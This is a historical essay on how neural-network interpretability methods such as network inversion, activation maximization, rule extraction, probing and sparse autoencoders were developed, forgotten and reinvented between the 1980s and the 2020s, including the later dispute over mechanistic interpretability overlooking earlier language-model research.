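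Both articles ended with a reply to the other side. McClelland and colleagues defended what their models could do and questioned how rational people really are, but didn't address the point that networks are hard to interpret. Griffiths and colleagues denied that the mind must literally use Bayes' rule. They noted that backpropagation itself can be described as an approximate search for the most probable weights, sometimes with a prior that favours small ones. The two approaches are therefore more compatible than the dispute suggests. A Bayesian treatment of a neural network's weights is also no easier to read than the network, so the readability of a Bayesian model comes from the hypotheses its designer chose.

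### How far connectionism faded

Timothy Rogers and James McClelland had thoroughly examined one of the networks in dispute. In *Semantic Cognition* (2004), they trained it to complete simple statements about living things. Given "canary" and "can", for example, it had to answer "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". They tracked the patterns of activity in its internal layers during training. At first the patterns for all the items were similar. Then the network separated plants from animals, and later the different kinds of each. Children's concepts develop in a similar order, from broad distinctions to finer ones.

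The internal patterns also explained specific mistakes. One version of the network was trained on dogs more often than on other animals, and for a while it called a goat a dog. It had not yet separated the goat from other animals, so it used the most common animal name. In another layer, the network grouped things differently depending on the question. For questions about what things can do, it treated all plants as alike, because the only thing any of them could do was grow. This is the kind of hidden-unit analysis Goldsmith had described, which links a network's internal activity to behaviour that psychologists want to explain. Rogers and McClelland could do this without labelling each unit because they compared whole patterns of activity.

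Other work continued. McLeod, Plaut and Shallice (2001), in *Connectionist modelling of word reading*, used a network's attractors to explain a paradoxical pattern of errors that people make when they read degraded words. A few years later, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph, in *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, rebuilt the 1996 reading network, damaged it and retrained it to see whether relearning could help explain brain-damaged patients' symptoms. This approach is close to McCloskey's idea of using networks like laboratory animals.

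No one seems to have published a count of connectionist papers by year, so the evidence for a decline comes from what participants wrote at the time. In 1988 Smolensky, a prominent connectionist, wrote that the approach had grown from "an obscure cult" into a movement so vigorous that meetings of the Cognitive Science Society had begun to look like pep rallies for it. Green, a critic, called connectionist modelling the dominant method of cognitive science in the 1990s and still described it as widespread in 2001. Perfors's remark about the popularity of Bayesian models came eleven years later.

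These statements suggest that connectionism lost its leading position during the 2000s. They can't show whether the number of connectionist papers fell, because a rival could have overtaken connectionism simply by growing faster. They also suggest that the change came later in cognitive science than in machine learning, where neural networks had already fallen out of favour by 2000, so psychologists were not simply following the engineers.

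Later retrospectives don't describe connectionism as abandoned either. *Connectionism and the Emergence of Mind* (Flusberg and McClelland, 2014) presented it as a current framework in a handbook of cognitive science. *Quasiregularity and its discontents* (Seidenberg and Plaut, 2014) looked back on the legacy of a long dispute over whether a network could learn English past tenses without explicit rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* places the movement's "ideological heyday" in the late twentieth century, but says that researchers have widely adopted its techniques even though few now call themselves connectionists. Flusberg, McClelland, Seidenberg and Plaut had all helped to build the field, so they had reason to emphasise its lasting influence.

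### Cognitive science returns to interpretation

Recent researchers have returned to psychology for ideas about how to study trained networks. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) compares most deep learning research to behaviourism, which explained behaviour by stimulus and response without referring to mental states. The paper calls methods behaviourist if they explain an output by identifying the important parts of the input. It compares mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside the network, to the cognitive revolution of the 1960s, when psychologists turned to mental representations and processes.

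Davies and Khakzar divide the work into *semantic interpretation*, which means working out what a network represents, and *algorithmic interpretation*, which means working out what operations it performs on those representations. Both belong to the middle of Marr's three levels. Davies and Khakzar point out that without interpretation, researchers can say very little about a trained network at this level beyond calling its lists of numbers the representations and its sequence of calculations the algorithm. Coltheart had made nearly the same point some thirty years earlier by distinguishing network architecture from functional architecture.

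Davies and Khakzar's historical introduction goes from the psychology of the 1960s to modern deep learning without mentioning connectionism or McCloskey. They do discuss a difficulty the connectionists knew well, that examining units one at a time can be misleading when representations are distributed.

Coltheart's doubt that training would find the solution people use matters less now, because someone who studies a language model to understand that model doesn't need it to work like a person. McCloskey's objection still applies to anyone who offers such a model as an explanation of human language. Coltheart's point about arbitrary starting weights also still matters, because an explanation of one trained network may not hold for another that learned the same task from different starting weights.

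## Which earlier methods deep learning researchers reinvented

Deep learning researchers reinvented at least one earlier method, finding an input that activates a chosen unit, about twenty years after others had published it. They knew about TREPAN, and several groups extended it, but similar methods also appeared under new names. They took up Elman's question with a different technique, training classifiers on hidden states. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into parts that people can understand, come from research that never stopped, although for most of its history that research had little to do with interpreting trained networks.

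Researchers independently reinvent a method when they arrive at it without having learned it from the earlier work. They knowingly revive it when they cite the earlier work and take it up after a gap, as Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav did with automaton extraction. A method has an unbroken descent when there is no long gap in work on it. A later paper's references are the best evidence of which happened, but they aren't conclusive, because people can know a paper and not cite it, or pick up an idea from a colleague without hearing where it came from.

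### Finding an input that excites a unit

Backpropagation computes how a network's error depends on each hidden unit, working back from the outputs. It can go one layer further and compute how the error depends on each input. A program can then hold the weights fixed and adjust the input step by step until the network produces a chosen output. In the late 1980s researchers called this *network inversion*.

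Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, looked for the input $x$ that brings the network's outputs $f_k(x)$ as close as possible to a set of targets $t_k$:

$$\min_x\; E(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \big(f_k(x)-t_k\big)^2, \qquad x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of each step. Suppose a network has a single output, $2x_1 - x_2$, and the target is 1. Starting from (0, 0) with steps of 0.1, the input moves to (0.2, −0.1), then (0.3, −0.15), and settles at (0.4, −0.2). Starting from (1, 0), it settles at (0.6, 0.2), which also gives 1. Linden and Kindermann warned that the result is not unique and depends on where the search begins. They still found inversion valuable for examining networks, including for detecting features.

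Twenty years later, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, looked for the input that most excites one hidden unit. If $h(x)$ is the unit's total input, the problem is

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert=\rho} h(x)$$

The limit on the overall size of $x$, $\rho$, is necessary because otherwise the program could often raise $h$ forever by making the input larger. They called the method *activation maximization*. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to the score $S_c$ that an image classifier gives to a class $c$, and replaced the fixed size with a penalty:

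$$\arg\max_I\; S_c(I) - \lambda\lVert I\rVert^2$$

All three methods keep the weights fixed, use backpropagation to get the gradient with respect to the input, and follow that gradient to a local optimum. They differ in the goal, the network, and the limit on the input.

| Work | Goal | Limit on the input | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linden and Kindermann | Outputs close to a chosen target | None | Any multilayer network with continuous units |
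| Erhan and colleagues | Highest total input to one hidden unit | Fixed size | Deep networks trained on digits or small patches of photographs |
| Simonyan and colleagues | Highest score for one class | Penalty on size | A convolutional network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes |

The change of goal mattered in practice, because the images were less clear when Simonyan and colleagues maximised the probability of a class instead. A program can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of the others. If two classes both score 2, each has a probability of 50%. Lowering the second score to −2 raises the first class's probability to 98% without making the image look any more like that class. The 1989 formula has the same weakness if the target requires every other output to be off.

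Erhan and colleagues' results were better than they had expected. They started the search from nine random images, and for most units in the third hidden layer, nearly all nine led to roughly the same pattern. Some patterns looked like parts of digits. Each unit's best pattern mostly excited only that unit when they tested it on the others. But with patches of 20 by 20 pixels instead of 12 by 12, the searches no longer led to the same pattern.

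In 2009, Erhan and colleagues described activation maximization as "new (to the best of our knowledge)". All but two of their references date from 2006 or later, and none concerns network inversion. This is very strong evidence that they reinvented the method independently. Simonyan and colleagues took the method from Erhan and colleagues, whom they credit in their 2013 paper. The oldest reference in that paper is from 1998.

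The decline of earlier research can't be the whole explanation, because researchers had already reinvented the method while the field was thriving. The idea is easy to have once one knows backpropagation. In a newsgroup message, *Re: Network Inversion*, Linden (1992) gave "a small history" of the subject. The first publication Linden had found was from 1986, by Ronald Williams, who also co-wrote the *Nature* letter on backpropagation that year. Williams trained a network on data for reading English aloud and sent the error back to its input layer. According to Linden, Miikkulainen and Dyer had reached the idea independently by 1988, and so had Linden and Kindermann.

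The work of Erhan and colleagues also had a much more recent precedent, a 2006 paper by Berkes and Wiskott in *Neural Computation*, which analysed model units the way neuroscientists study what a cell in the visual system responds to. Erhan and colleagues compared their own approach to neuroscience but did not cite this paper, which was then three years old. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, a web page from Stanford, cites the two works together.

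Simonyan and colleagues' paper contains another old idea in a new form. To show which pixels matter to a decision, they calculated $\partial S_c/\partial I$, the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the class score, and displayed it as a *saliency map*. The "causal index" of 1990 multiplied the weights along each path from an input to an output and added up the products. The derivative does the same, but also multiplies each path by the slope of its hidden unit, which is how strongly that unit currently responds to a change in its input.

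In the earlier example, the weights are 2 and −1 into two hidden units and 3 and 4 out of them, so the causal index is 2. A hidden unit that is half on has a slope of 0.25, and one that is almost fully on has a slope of about 0.01. If the first unit is half on and the second almost fully on, the derivative is 2 × 0.25 × 3 − 1 × 0.01 × 4 = 1.46. If the first is almost fully on and the second half on, it is 0.06 − 1 = −0.94. Increasing the input raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second, which a single index for the whole network cannot show. The saliency map was therefore an improvement on the older measure, though related to it. Simonyan and colleagues cite one precedent, a 2010 paper by Baehrens and colleagues on explaining individual classifications, but nothing on the measures of the 1990s.

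### Fitting a simple model to a network's answers

Researchers continued to discuss and extend TREPAN, which grows a decision tree from a network's answers to queries. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models (2018)* describes TREPAN and a successor, Boz's DecText, which tried four new ways of choosing a test and pruned the tree to keep fidelity high. *A Survey of Neural Trees (2022)* lists other successors. Dancey and colleagues kept TREPAN's made-up examples but used a standard tree-learning program, Young and colleagues adapted it to models with continuous outputs, and Faifer and colleagues added fuzzy conditions. *X-TREPAN (2015)* extended it to regression, where the answer is a number. *Concept Tree (2019)* kept its m-of-n tests but grouped related variables into concepts to make the tests easier to understand.

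These few extensions knowingly built on earlier work, but the terminology changed. *Concept Tree* calls a tree fitted to imitate another model a "surrogate" tree, while *Interpretability via Model Extraction (2017)* uses "model extraction" for fitting a tree to any black-box model. The 2017 paper says that earlier approaches to model extraction focused on specific families of models and used their internal structure. That description doesn't fit TREPAN, which needed only a classifier's outputs.

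LIME became far better known than any of these. *Why Should I Trust You? (2016)* introduced it as a way to explain a single prediction of any classifier. As *Why Should You Trust My Explanation? (2019)* summarises it, LIME samples inputs near the one in question, records the classifier's answers, and fits a linear model that uses only a few features. Both LIME and TREPAN look for a simple model $g$ that agrees with a complex one, $f$, on sampled inputs $z$, which one can write as

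$$\min_g\; \sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $\pi(z)$ says how much each input counts and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated models. (TREPAN approximates this by adding one test at a time and has a fixed limit on size.) For TREPAN, $\pi$ covers all the inputs the network is likely to receive. For LIME, it covers only the neighbourhood of one input.

Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" only when two features are both on. Near (1, 1), switching off either feature changes the answer, and the linear model $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ fits perfectly, so both features look important. Near (0, 0), switching on either feature alone changes nothing, so both get a weight of zero. A tree with two tests describes the classifier in every case. LIME's local linear models don't provide this overall description, but they can still give useful information about a classifier that no small tree could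 match.

LIME's developers also tested their explanations on people, which Craven had not done. Non-experts who saw the explanations could pick which of two classifiers would work better in the real world. They could also improve an untrustworthy classifier of newsgroup messages by choosing which features it should use.

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, blamed the difficulty of explaining a network's decisions on its "distributed hierarchical representations". Hinton had helped to describe the problem in 1986, so here at least the memory of one researcher connects the two periods. Their solution was to express the network's knowledge as a tree whose tests give probabilities. *A Survey of Techniques All Classifiers Can Learn from Deep Networks (2019)* describes how it works. Each test $i$ has its own weights $w_i$ and bias $b_i$, and an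 input $x$ takes one of the two branches with probability

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ controls how decisive the test is.

The tree was less accurate than the network but generalised better than a tree learned directly from the data. Craven had found the same pattern on six tasks. The tree shows which few tests led to a given decision, but each test is a weighted sum over every input, like a hidden unit, so someone still has to look at the weights and say what they detect.

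TREPAN's influence on LIME and the soft decision tree is less certain than its influence on its direct extensions. The general idea had been in the literature for twenty years, and surveys of explanation methods cover the old and new versions together. This line of work as a whole is best described as a knowing revival of earlier methods, although some papers give incomplete accounts of their predecessors.

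### Reading properties from hidden states

Elman tracked how a recurrent network's hidden state changed as the network read a sentence. Barez and colleagues explain that he used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Researchers can't directly plot states with dozens of hidden units, but they can draw the path along two or three of these directions. They then have to recognise what a direction stands for, such as whether a noun is the subject or the object.

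To build a *probe*, a researcher first chooses a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and labels many examples. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the network's hidden state $h$, keeping the network's own weights fixed. For a yes-or-no property, the simplest probe is $p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$, where training sets only $w$ and $b$.

Principal component analysis and probing can give different answers about the same network. If one hidden unit moves from 0 to 1 over each sentence, while another is at 0.48 for singular nouns and 0.52 for plural ones, principal component analysis would mainly show the first unit because it varies much more. A probe trained to distinguish singular from plural nouns would put its boundary at 0.50 on the second unit and make no mistakes. This would prove that the distinction is present in the hidden units, but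 not that the network uses it.

Probing spread quickly. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, date focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural models from 2016 and list about ten early probing papers up to 2018. Barez and colleagues add two from 2015, by Gupta and colleagues and by Köhn, and say the work flourished between 2016 and 2019. Davies and Khakzar describe one influential result, that the language model BERT seemed to recognise surface features in its early layers, grammar in later ones and meaning last.

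Deep learning researchers most likely inherited the kind of network and the question from the connectionists but developed the technique of probing themselves, so it doesn't look like a simple reinvention. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace part of the background to research on word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers and became very popular after 2013. That research is a closer ancestor of probing than Elman's plots. But the recurrent language models that researchers probed descended from Elman's 1990 network, as Mueller and colleagues note, so those researchers had very likely heard of Elman. This account is a conjecture, since a shared ancestor doesn't show where the idea of probing came from.

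### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding has the clearest continuous history. It represents each example $x$ as a combination of features $d_k$ from a large dictionary, using as few of them as possible. A common form of the problem is

$$\min_{a,\,d}\; \Big\lVert x - \sum_k a_k d_k\Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_k |a_k|$$

The first part measures how badly the combination reproduces the example, and the second penalises using many features or using them strongly. The features need a fixed length, because otherwise a program could shrink the penalty by making them longer. Olshausen and Field showed in *Nature* in 1996 that a sparse code for patches of photographs of natural scenes develops features like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

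A sparse autoencoder solves nearly the same problem, but the example is the activity $h$ of a layer in another trained network. One layer of units computes the strengths, for instance as $a = \max(0, Wh+b)$, and a second layer adds up the features to reproduce $h$. Researchers then try to interpret each feature instead of each hidden unit.

This helps with distributed representations. Suppose two hidden units encode three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the observed activity is (−1, 1.74). The first unit alone is hard to interpret, since the second and third concepts both lower its activity. The observed activity is twice the second direction, so one explanation is that only the second concept is present, with strength 2. But the strengths 1, 3 and 1 give the same activity, because the three directions sum to zero. The penalty is 2 for the first explanation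 and 5 for the second, so the program chooses the first, which is simpler. That choice will usually be right if the network rarely has many concepts active at once.

Barez and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders build directly on this research, and cite work from 1996, 2000, 2006 and 2011. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite several studies of sparse codes for language from 2018 onwards, before sparse autoencoders became popular in 2023. The longest gap in this sequence is the seven years from 2011 to 2018.

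This line of research included some analysis of hidden units during the supposed gap. Erhan and colleagues trained some of their networks on Olshausen and Field's collection of image patches, and compared their method with a 2008 method by Honglak Lee and colleagues, who had trained a deep network to keep few units active. To see what a unit in the second hidden layer detected, Lee and colleagues added together the first-layer patterns that fed it, in proportion to the weights, and found detectors for corners. The technique therefore descended from earlier work without a break, but mostly through research on vision and unsupervised learning, with little contribution from people who extracted rules or modelled reading.

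### How researchers lost track of earlier work

New names are the best-documented cause of this reinvention. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science database for "Explainable Artificial Intelligence" and found one paper each for 2004, 2005 and 2006, two for 2017 and 22 for 2018. For "Interpretable Machine Learning", the number rose from 4 in 2014 to 960 in 2024. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list seven papers that introduced rule-extraction methods between 2003 and 2007, and only a search for rule extraction would find most of them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that people who work on mechanistic interpretability may not use that term either. Their quantitative analysis starts in 2015.

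Inversion was at a further disadvantage because its developers changed what they used it for. A network that predicts the result of an action can be inverted to find the action that will bring about a desired result. According to Linden's history, Thrun, Möller and Linden used this in 1990 to balance a pole on a moving cart, and others applied it to robot arms. By 1992, much of Linden's list concerned control and exploration. Someone looking for ways to examine a network in 2009 would have had little reason to read papers on robot arms. The list is good evidence that these researchers moved on to other problems. But nobody seems to have traced the careers of hidden-unit analysts in general, so it is conjecture that such moves broke the continuity elsewhere.

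Publishing in separate venues probably contributed to this reinvention, though the explanation fits some methods better than others. Linden's references are spread over the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference, an Austrian conference on artificial intelligence, the journal *Parallel Computing* and several meetings on neural networks. But two related papers appeared in 1990 and 1991 at NIPS, a conference where deep learning researchers also published. The case is stronger for rule extraction, because papers on it stopped appearing in the main machine learning venues after 1995. A similar separation later developed between research on language and the rest of machine learning. Saphra found that more than three times as many papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020 cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any of the main language conferences.

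Mueller and colleagues describe a shift after 2012 from networks built for a single study to shared ones. This shift helps explain why earlier findings had so little influence, but not why researchers would forget a method such as inversion, which works on any network with continuous units.

A method plausibly survives better when it comes with a popular program, but the evidence is mixed. Few data mining products included rule extraction. By 1995 a neural network simulator from the University of Stuttgart offered inversion as a built-in function, but this did not keep inversion in circulation. Later tools were easier to apply to the networks people cared about. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) came with two open-source programs that worked on a trained image classifier with minimal setup. One showed each layer's activity live as a person moved in front of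 a webcam. The other ran activation maximization with new penalties that made the images more recognisable. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe a counterpart for language models, TransformerLens, which lets researchers record, remove or replace internal activity while a model runs.

### What recent histories say about 1995 to 2009

Histories of interpretability also shape what newcomers know, and three recent ones treat these fifteen years very differently. Bau goes from the symmetry network of 1986 to AlexNet in 2012 without mentioning any attempt to interpret a neural network in between. In this account, computer scientists dealt with the problem by setting networks aside in favour of models designed to be readable, such as decision trees. In the late 1990s growing quantities of data then showed that those models did not scale as well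 as some opaque ones. Bau credits psychologists with the practice of interpreting a model after training, and calls it foreign to the usual habits of computer scientists. That is too simple, because Towell, Shavlik, Craven and Thrun were computer scientists who did exactly this. (Bau wrote the history as an introduction for students and left the development of such methods to a second chapter.)

Mueller and colleagues give the fullest account. Their main narrative of the period mentions Craven and Shavlik in 1995, Krishnan and colleagues in 1999, Boz in 2002, Tzeng and Ma in 2005, and Erhan and colleagues in 2009. These papers span the period without a large gap, but they are a small sample, since El Mekkaoui and colleagues list 41 papers on rule extraction from 1996 to 2012. Mueller and colleagues' claim that researchers had not yet become interested in intervening on networks is more doubtful.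 Plaut and Shallice had already intervened on networks in 1993, when they deliberately damaged the networks' internals to see which reading errors would follow. They wanted to explain brain damage, so a historian looking for methods of explaining networks could easily miss their work.

Barez and colleagues trace the study of network internals through Elman's work and the extraction of automata, up to Omlin and Giles in 1996. Their main narrative then skips to the visualisation of AlexNet in 2014. They liken recent work on circuits (small groups of components that together perform a task) to the earlier extraction of automata. They also cite papers on sparse coding from the intervening years, but they don't mention that dozens of people were still extracting rules in 2000.

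Surveys with a narrower purpose can cover an even shorter period. Sawant and Krejčí limited their review mainly to work from 2018 onwards and excluded "outdated works" that they did not consider relevant to the foundations of mechanistic interpretability or to recent methods. Limiting a review by date is normal, but someone who learns the field from such reviews won't find out that anyone had tried these ideas before.

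### The complaint against mechanistic interpretability

The best-known argument over neglected work concerns papers that were only a few years old. Chris Olah first used the term *mechanistic interpretability* publicly in 2020, to distinguish the study of circuits in image classifiers from saliency maps. In 2021, researchers in his group turned to language models. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they did so without engaging the natural language processing (NLP) researchers who were already studying such models. Those researchers had held their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018.

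Several researchers complained publicly that earlier work was being overlooked. Yonatan Belinkov wrote in 2023 that one paper failed to engage with about five years of research. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that this research included direct precedents and improved baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe also give the example of activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activity with the activity from a different input to find out whether that part affects the answer. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, credited the method to a 2022 paper, but two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

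Newcomers had few chances to learn this. Many came from outside machine learning, and until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing at all because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Popular tutorials covered only literature from 2021 or 2022 onward. Many language researchers, in turn, didn't know that this community existed.

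Defenders of mechanistic interpretability have some good answers. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, they argue that studying mechanisms in detail gave deeper insight than earlier methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe, despite their criticism, agree that the study of circuits was new in computer vision. They also say that work on *induction heads*, pairs of components that continue a repeated pattern in a text, went beyond earlier studies, which had described such components one at a time. And they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. Nanda conceded, however, that researchers in mechanistic interpretability had begun to publish at general machine learning conferences but not in the specialised venues for interpreting language models.

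Another defence is that describing an old idea in new terms can be productive. Stephen Casper, who posts on an AI safety forum, accepted that this sometimes happens but denied that it justified the safety researchers' isolation. His example was *polysemanticity*, the tendency of one unit to respond to several unrelated concepts. Other researchers already had a literature on "disentanglement", which means training networks so that different parts represent different things. Casper thought this literature had produced useful methods, while the safety researchers' separate work on building interpretable networks had not. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart had made the basic observation in 1986, when they described units that each help to code many concepts.

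Saphra and Wiegreffe's own history is also incomplete. Apart from earlier research on word vectors, its account of interpreting language networks starts in 2016, long after Elman's work. Their complaint shows how quickly one research community can lose track of another, even when both are growing. The two groups were separated by their backgrounds and where they published, not by a decline in research.

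### What the forgetting cost

Casper claimed that the isolation had caused redundant work and "generational confusion and insularity", and reported being confused and limited by the differences in terminology. This is testimony from someone who worked in the field, but nobody has estimated how much time researchers lost. In the case of inversion it was probably very little, because the method can be stated in one short formula and Erhan and colleagues needed only ordinary gradient ascent to apply it.

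Deep learning researchers might have gained more from the earlier results than from the method. Linden and Kindermann had already warned in 1989 that the result of inversion depends on the starting point. Erhan and colleagues were surprised when different starting points led to the same pattern, and then found that this stopped happening with larger images. A reader of the 1989 paper would have been suspicious of the first result and expected the second. Linden and Kindermann had also pointed out that inversion easily produces counterexamples close to the boundary between two classes. A person could label these correctly and add them to the training data to move the boundary. Researchers later made networks more reliable in a similar way by using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network.

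The history of probing is better evidence that overlooking earlier work can make conclusions wrong as well as unoriginal. If a probe predicts a property correctly 90% of the time on a trained network and 85% of the time on one with random weights, training accounts for only five percentage points. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that without proper experimental design, many probing methods appeared to extract *more* information from random representations than from trained ones. By 2019 researchers had proposed better baselines and simpler probes to deal with this. Later work in mechanistic interpretability faced many of the same criticisms, and Belinkov complained partly that researchers had ignored these improvements.

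LIME had a weakness that Craven had encountered in 1996, when TREPAN sampled each feature separately and generated unrealistic telephone faults. Sawant and Krejčí report that LIME and a related method, SHAP, often treat features as independent even when they are strongly dependent, which can distort the explanations. It is impossible to say whether better knowledge of Craven's thesis would have prevented the problem, since sampling realistic combinations of features is difficult even for someone who knows that it matters.
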